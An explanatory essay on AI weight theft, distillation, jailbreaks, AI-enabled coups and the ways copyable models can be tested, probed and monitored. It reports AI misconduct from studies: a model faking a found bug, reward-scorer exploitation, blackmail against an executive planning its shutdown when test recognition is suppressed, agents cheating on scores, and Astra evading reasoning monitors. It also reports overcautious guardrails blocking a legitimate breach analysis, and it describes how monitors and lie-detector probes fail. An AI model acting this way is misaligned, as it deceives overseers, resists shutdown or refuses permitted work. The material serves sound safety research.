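Someone who steals an AI system and has a great deal of computing power could also run a firm with hardly any staff. Copying a file of weights gives the thief as many workers as their hardware can run, whereas a company that hires away a rival's best engineer gains one person and the rival loses her. The owner of the weights still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed for months, and the owner cannot take the copy back even after noticing.

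A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. If outsiders had already held the weights on their own machines, no order could have cut off their access.

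### Getting the file out

A trillion-weight model stored as a one-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

A server that runs a language model has little reason to send data so fast, because its answers are text. Suppose it writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its users together. At about four bytes per token, that is 40 kilobytes a second. If the operator blocks anything faster, then

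time to copy the weights = size of the file / permitted rate = 10^12 bytes / 40,000 bytes per second ≈ 290 days

A thief who controlled 100 such servers could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in three days, so the operator has to monitor their combined traffic. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the file onto a drive and carrying it out.

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers protecting their model weights. Their report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and level 5 should stop a state that has made stealing the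 weights a priority.

Developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, puts most leading developers between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. If these estimates are right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model. In 2025, Anthropic said its security standard should protect its weights from most attackers, but not from state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Reaching level 5 involves work on buildings and hardware, so a developer that wants to get there by 2028 or 2029 has to start planning now.

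Attackers can also get technical details or access to a model. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The group could use the model but, as far as the article reports, did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out.

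### What a thief still needs

A thief needs hardware to run stolen weights. A criminal gang might rent the two large servers that a trillion-weight model needs and run a handful of instances. To run millions, it would need datacenters, which only large companies and some governments have. The most dangerous thief is therefore a state, and current security is also least likely to stop a state.

A thief may also need know-how, because someone with only the weights could use the model but might struggle to build a better one. A later RAND report points out that a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its insights about algorithms are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Those insights can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Poaching a human genius therefore still has some value, because an engineer who changes employer brings knowledge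 that the weights do not contain.

A thief also misses any improvements the owner makes to the model after the theft. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a thief who steals the best model has four to eight months before anyone can download something similar. The advantage would last longer for a state with good researchers of its own, which could use the stolen model to speed up work on the next one.

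### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker with an account can copy part of a model's ability through distillation, without breaking in. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attacks in which someone sends a model millions of questions and trains a new model on the replies.

According to Lawfare, Anthropic says Chinese developers used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so no single account would necessarily look suspicious. In September 2026, three US security agencies claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called the campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement"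 of the companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop.

These are accusations by a government and by competing companies, and the totals don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the copied answers. A few billion tokens is a small fraction of the trillions that a large model is trained on, though answers from a stronger model may teach more per token than ordinary text. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that models made this way do not match the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned that the copiers can strip out safety protections.

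### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them. The developer cannot see what people do with the model, fix faults in downloaded copies, or take the model back. Anyone with modest hardware and some skill can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

Because open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, a safeguard on a closed model mostly delays misuse. If a closed model becomes able to give dangerous advice in January, an open model may be able to do the same between May and September. Defenders can use those months to repair software or prepare treatments. The lag is an average over many abilities, so it could be longer or shorter for a particular danger.

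No single company or government can switch off a model with open weights, so people who depend on one are safer from an order like the one that took Fable 5 away. A hosted model has a central switch, which makes it safer against misuse but also gives great influence to whoever controls the switch.

### One safeguard for every user

Someone planning a crime that needs expert help has to find an expert, persuade her and trust her not to call the police. If 1,000 people have such plans, each approaches five experts, and one expert in 1,000 would agree, about five of the plotters get help.

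If all 1,000 turn to the same AI model, none of them gets help while its safeguards hold. But once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and posts it online, all of them can use it the same afternoon, and separate instances of the model can advise them all at once.

The order against Fable 5 came after researchers at Amazon discovered a jailbreak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the jailbroken model found several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. These results were less alarming because other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code.

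Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but conceded that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". Someone who keeps rewording a request may eventually succeed, although the company can close their account before then.

A safeguard's mistakes also affect every user. The new filter rejects more harmless programming requests than the old one did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked closed AI models to help analyse the break-in. Their guardrails blocked the requests, although a human security expert would have understood who was asking and why. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

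### Novices in a laboratory

Millions of copies of an expert are dangerous only if their advice makes people better at causing harm. The largest public test of this in biology had fairly reassuring results for the models of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

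The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group received instructions for the tasks, and the judges did not know which group had produced which results.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days earlier. It also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less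 likely.

The effect may have been modest partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Forty percent of the AI group also never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to do something by hand.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

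The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Most of the work was done before GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in its last weeks, and the models of 2026 are much more capable. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held people back, and users have had more practice in asking models for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and it simplified some of the tasks, so success in it would not mean that a person could carry out a whole project alone.

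The effect of AI advice on misuse depends on how many people try as well as how much the advice helps each of them. If it made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and led three times as many people to try, the expected number of successes would be 4.2 times as high. A trial that pays its participants to attempt the tasks cannot measure how many more people would try.

A result about laboratory skills does not carry over to computer crime, which a model can commit by itself. People familiar with the Hugging Face attack told Business Standard that the models needed hours for a break-in that would take a talented hacker a couple of weeks.

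### People who can refuse

While most criminals want help with one plan, a ruler or a company needs help from thousands of people every day, any of whom may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A leader who wants to take power illegally needs the help of soldiers, officials and police officers, some of whom will object or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection, because a leader would no longer need these people if AI systems could do their jobs and obeyed only him. Heads of government, generals and the heads of AI companies could all seize power this way.

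Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model always decide alike, the chance is 99%. Both figures are extremes, because soldiers influence one another and instances of a model do not behave identically. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack described a single outright refusal and no attempt to warn a human.

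The similarity of copies could also protect people. If a model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them, and a leader could not win the copies over one at a time, as he might with human soldiers. But whoever controls the weights could retrain the model to obey, or replace it with another. The protection therefore depends on who can change the model and who else would find out.

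Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. Someone at a developer might train a model to seem law-abiding while serving one person, then sell it to the army. If AI systems build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. This might happen through subliminal learning, even without malicious code.

The third danger in their account is exclusive access, when a small group can use the most powerful systems before anyone else. Some governments now have a say in who gets this access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a US executive order under which the government would get a voluntary preview of some new models before any other partner. It argues that decisions about who may use leading models are moving out of open politics. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also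 asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Officials have good security reasons to see a dangerous model early, but in setting such rules they also decide who cannot use it.

A coup of this kind is still well beyond present systems. Language models cannot occupy a television station or arrest a judge, so a leader would need human soldiers until robots could replace them. Dismissing the people who might refuse his orders would also be a large risk for him, because nobody would be left to stop the AI systems if they turned out to have goals different from his.

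### One mind in every post

A company's owner has a milder version of the ruler's problem, because managers may pursue their own careers or misunderstand what the owner wants. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that solves this problem by filling every post with AI.

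His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot supervise 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would plan every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned and send out new, specialised ones. The firm could also duplicate its best engineers, or a whole team that had worked well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

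Patel expects such firms to grow larger than present ones. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained companies as a way to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work through the market. If copies can coordinate at almost no cost, a company has more reason to do everything itself instead of buying from other firms. Any competitor could copy equally good workers, so the company would rely on its data and models for protection against rivals, and theft would matter even more than it does today.

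Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Part of it requires copies to merge what they learn on the job, which present models cannot do reliably. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so if one mind filled every post in a company, no manager would be likely to notice what the chief executive had missed.

Patel himself raises a related difficulty, which he takes from Gwern Branwen. A company needs an outside test of whether its plans work, and in a market that test is profit or loss. Suppose the central mind wrongly believes that customers want cheaper phones with worse cameras. A million copies can refine the plan without finding the error, but falling sales will reveal it. A firm that had absorbed all its competitors would get a much weaker signal, because customers would have nowhere else to go. Patel therefore doubts that one company must take over the whole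 economy, though he thinks better AI could shift the balance towards larger firms.

A company's owners might not share in the power it gains. In Patel's firm, the AI managers know everything that happens, while the shareholders know about as much as they do now, which he puts at "roughly nothing". A worse conflict of interest, between managers and owners, would replace the old one between managers and staff. Shareholders could still vote to replace the AI chief executive, but they might have to rely on its own reports to decide whether they should.

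Access to computing power also limits how much control one firm can gain. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running its central mind. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 5.7 million H100 chips, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025. Patel has argued elsewhere that demand for AI workers could push the rent to $250,000 per chip a year. At that price, the same money would rent only 400,000 chips. Rival companies and governments would also bid for them.

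But scarce hardware may also help someone who already holds power. Large datacenters are few and easy to find. A government could therefore deprive its opponents of their AI workforce by seizing a few buildings or cutting off their electricity, which would be much easier than rounding up a million human experts.

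## Do the same properties make an AI system easier to oversee than a person?

An AI system is hard to contain because it can be copied, saved and edited, but the same properties let overseers do things to it that no employer or police force can do to a person. They can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, look at the calculations behind an answer, correct every copy they control, or stop an instance and restart it later with nothing lost.

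### The same situation 3,000 times

Suppose a model handles a firm's payments. Whenever a bill looks wrong, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the records to hide the problem. If a tester runs that situation 3,000 times, each time in a fresh instance and independently of the others, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

A human accountant can face the situation for the first time only once, so if she has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding the problem, she will almost certainly pass the firm's test. The firm would learn less from repeating the test, because she would remember it.

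Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that copying a mind can provide large datasets for predicting how its copies will behave. Developers already compare models on the same tasks at a scale no employer could match with job candidates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

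A model that passes every trial in a test may still fail in rare cases. If it passes all of n independent trials, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be just under 1 in 1,000, and at that rate a model that does 10 million tasks a day would fail almost 10,000 times a day. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

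Those trials also cover only the situations that somebody thought to build. A manager can use her own experience to guess how an accountant would react to a bribe or a fire, but she has much less basis for guessing what a language model will do in a situation unlike its tests. The results may also no longer hold after someone changes the model or its tools.

### Changing one detail

An overseer can restore a saved instance and change one sentence in the text it has read. In the payments example, a tester might run 500 instances that have read about an upcoming audit and 500 that have not. If 10 of the first group and 40 of the second hide the problem, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Since nothing else in the set-up differed, mentioning the audit probably changed the behaviour.

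Investigators could do the same after a real accident. They could restore the text from just before the harmful step, remove one instruction and see whether the model still takes that step. They would also have to recreate the websites and programs the model was using.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could help to judge later changes to it. An old version would see how a modification turned out and could approve or veto it. This would be useful if the modification also removed the new version's wish to reverse it. However, the old version would need sound judgment and an understanding of its successor.

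Attackers can use the same methods. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use it on every other copy.

### Reading a model's unspoken words

A model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a token and choosing the next one. Anyone who runs the model can record all of them, while nobody can record all the activity of a living brain. Working out what the numbers mean is difficult.

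In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

word scores = U × normalise(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. J is a table that describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. U is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words give a rough description of what the model is processing, even if the model never writes them.

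In one test, Claude had to find a flaw in some code, failed, and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the point where Claude changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception. Another model had been secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in that model even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but not in a comparison model without that training.

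The method has large gaps. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, some readings make no sense, and the first third or so of the network is mostly unreadable. A well-practised behaviour might also bypass the part of the model the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these words would catch every harmful plan.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that trains Claude to explain its own activations in English, then trains a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the explanation. The method helped researchers discover that some training data had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. But accurate reconstruction does not prove that a person will understand the explanation correctly, because the two copies might use words in the same unusual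 way.

### Lie detectors for models

Overseers can also train a probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in activations. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* tested probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own hidden goal from honest denials of goals it did not have. On five of the eight models, a probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

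In one case, the probe did not flag a model's denial of a hidden goal as a lie. Further tests suggested that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. Once the text included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe could flag the model's denials as false. A lie detector may therefore miss a harmful goal if the model does not represent itself as having it.

Detection also works better on some models and some kinds of lie than others. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites research warning against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of what a model believes.

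Even a good detector produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If 1,000 answers in a million are lies, it catches 950 of them but also flags almost 50,000 honest answers. Fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are lies, so somebody still has to investigate to find out which ones.

Probes and lenses require access to the model's activations, so a customer or regulator who can only send the model questions can repeat tests but cannot examine its activations.

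### When the model recognises the test

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional situation in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs, the model's reasoning described the situation as a test. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The researchers then suppressed the activations associated with words such as "fake" and "simulation". The model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7% (13 of 180). It still refused in the rest, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

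More trials alone would not have solved this problem. By the rule for clean results, no blackmail in 180 runs suggests a rate below about 1.7%. But that limit applies to a model that usually thinks it is being tested. When the researchers made the model less likely to recognise the test, the observed rate was about four times the limit. (Altering activations may also have had other effects, so 7% is not an estimate of what the model would do in a real company.)

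Test recognition may also be much more common in tests than in ordinary use. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's language-based method found signs of it on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in fewer than 1% of conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Some of that difference is useful to testers, because they know to trust a result less when test recognition rises.

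A human employee may also behave better when she knows that someone is watching, but her employer cannot temporarily suppress that awareness to find out how much difference it makes.

### One correction for every copy

When a firm wants 1,000 employees to stop making a mistake, it has to teach each of them, and some will forget. A developer can train one copy of a model and put the new weights on all its servers.

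Gurnee and colleagues tried this kind of correction on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained it to write about honesty and other principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks where a role encouraged deception, its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, where 1 meant openly promoting the deceptive aim. Every instance that loads the retrained weights would start with the same change.

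A bad correction spreads just as easily, but a developer can limit the harm by first sending 1% of tasks to the new version. If the model handles 10 million tasks a day and the new version fails once in 1,000, this trial would cause about 100 failures a day, compared with 10,000 if every server ran the new version. The developer can then go back to the old weights. But agents may still have notes that contain the mistake, and the developer cannot update copies that somebody else has downloaded or stolen.

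Stopping a model is also less drastic than detaining a person, because a saved instance does not age or lose its skills. In 2026, OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, prioritizing safety work.

Overseers can act on weaker evidence when they can pause an AI instance, because they can restart it from the same point if the alarm proves false. The pause may still harm customers who need the system, and a rival company may continue working in the meantime.

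If some digital minds deserve moral consideration, stored copies could also matter to the minds themselves. Bostrom and Shulman propose keeping enough information to restore advanced AI systems later, with storage spending of perhaps around 0.1% of what the systems cost to run. That would let society restrict a potentially dangerous system now and compensate it after the danger has passed.

### Copies that work on safety

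Running many instances of a model also gives overseers more researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to use Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and answering harmful requests.

For each failure, five instances worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored each model on several tests. If a model's score rose from b to s, where 1 is perfect, the share of the gap it had closed was

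(s − b) / (1 − b)

The program multiplied the shares for n tests and took the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The agents had to find methods that worked on all the tests.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

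The setup of the comparison with people favoured the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but could not see its results and improve it. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so some of their results were probably lucky. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour, so a developer could afford to test many more ideas with agents.

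The corrections may have weakened instruction-following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The corrections still passed the experiment's checks because the samples were too small to confirm drops of that size.

Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This suggests that people might use current models to help correct stronger successors. But the experiment depended on failures that an audit could already measure. People can't ask agents to correct a failure that nobody has noticed, and a failure that appears only after days of work would make each experiment much slower.

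In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

### Do the checkers miss the same things?

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and other instances of the same model checked them for cheating. The broader safety audits used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to question the corrected models and to judge their answers. If Claude models shared a mistaken view of honest behaviour, a proposed method could teach that mistake to the corrected models, and the Claude models used as checkers and judges could approve the result.

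The monitors found cheating connected to 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these cases involved running the same model again in the hope of a lucky score, and none produced a method that the researchers reported as their best. The study shows that a model can catch some misconduct by its own copies, but not how much the monitors missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

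The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, which was already common in published research. Searching for more unusual ideas led to better audit results for power seeking but worse ones for flattery.

*When activation oracles learn not to read* gives more direct evidence that training can create a blind spot in an AI checker, in this case a model that describes another model's activations. After extra training on a particular concept, a checker could fail to name that concept, while a version without that training could name it. The failing checker still contained the information and was usually confident in its wrong answer.

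Copies of a model often share errors, so a second copy adds less protection as a monitor than it seems to. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss exactly the same actions. Overseers can reduce this overlap by combining different kinds of evidence, such as tests with fixed answers, internal probes, checks by models from other companies and human review of a random sample.

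*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes AI agents that choose among several inspection tools, and argues that a capable agent like this should make deception hard to hide. That is plausible when the tools fail in different ways, but less reassuring if one model interprets all their results and fails to recognize the deception.

### Written reasoning may become less useful

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of a harmful plan. A person's private thoughts leave no such record. But written reasoning helps only if it includes the considerations that affect what the model does.

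OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, so a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check.

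Design changes could make AI systems harder to oversee. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concerns about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more reasoning before it writes a word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps.

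Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring. Without one, a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable could lose customers to a competitor with a faster model whose reasoning is harder to read.
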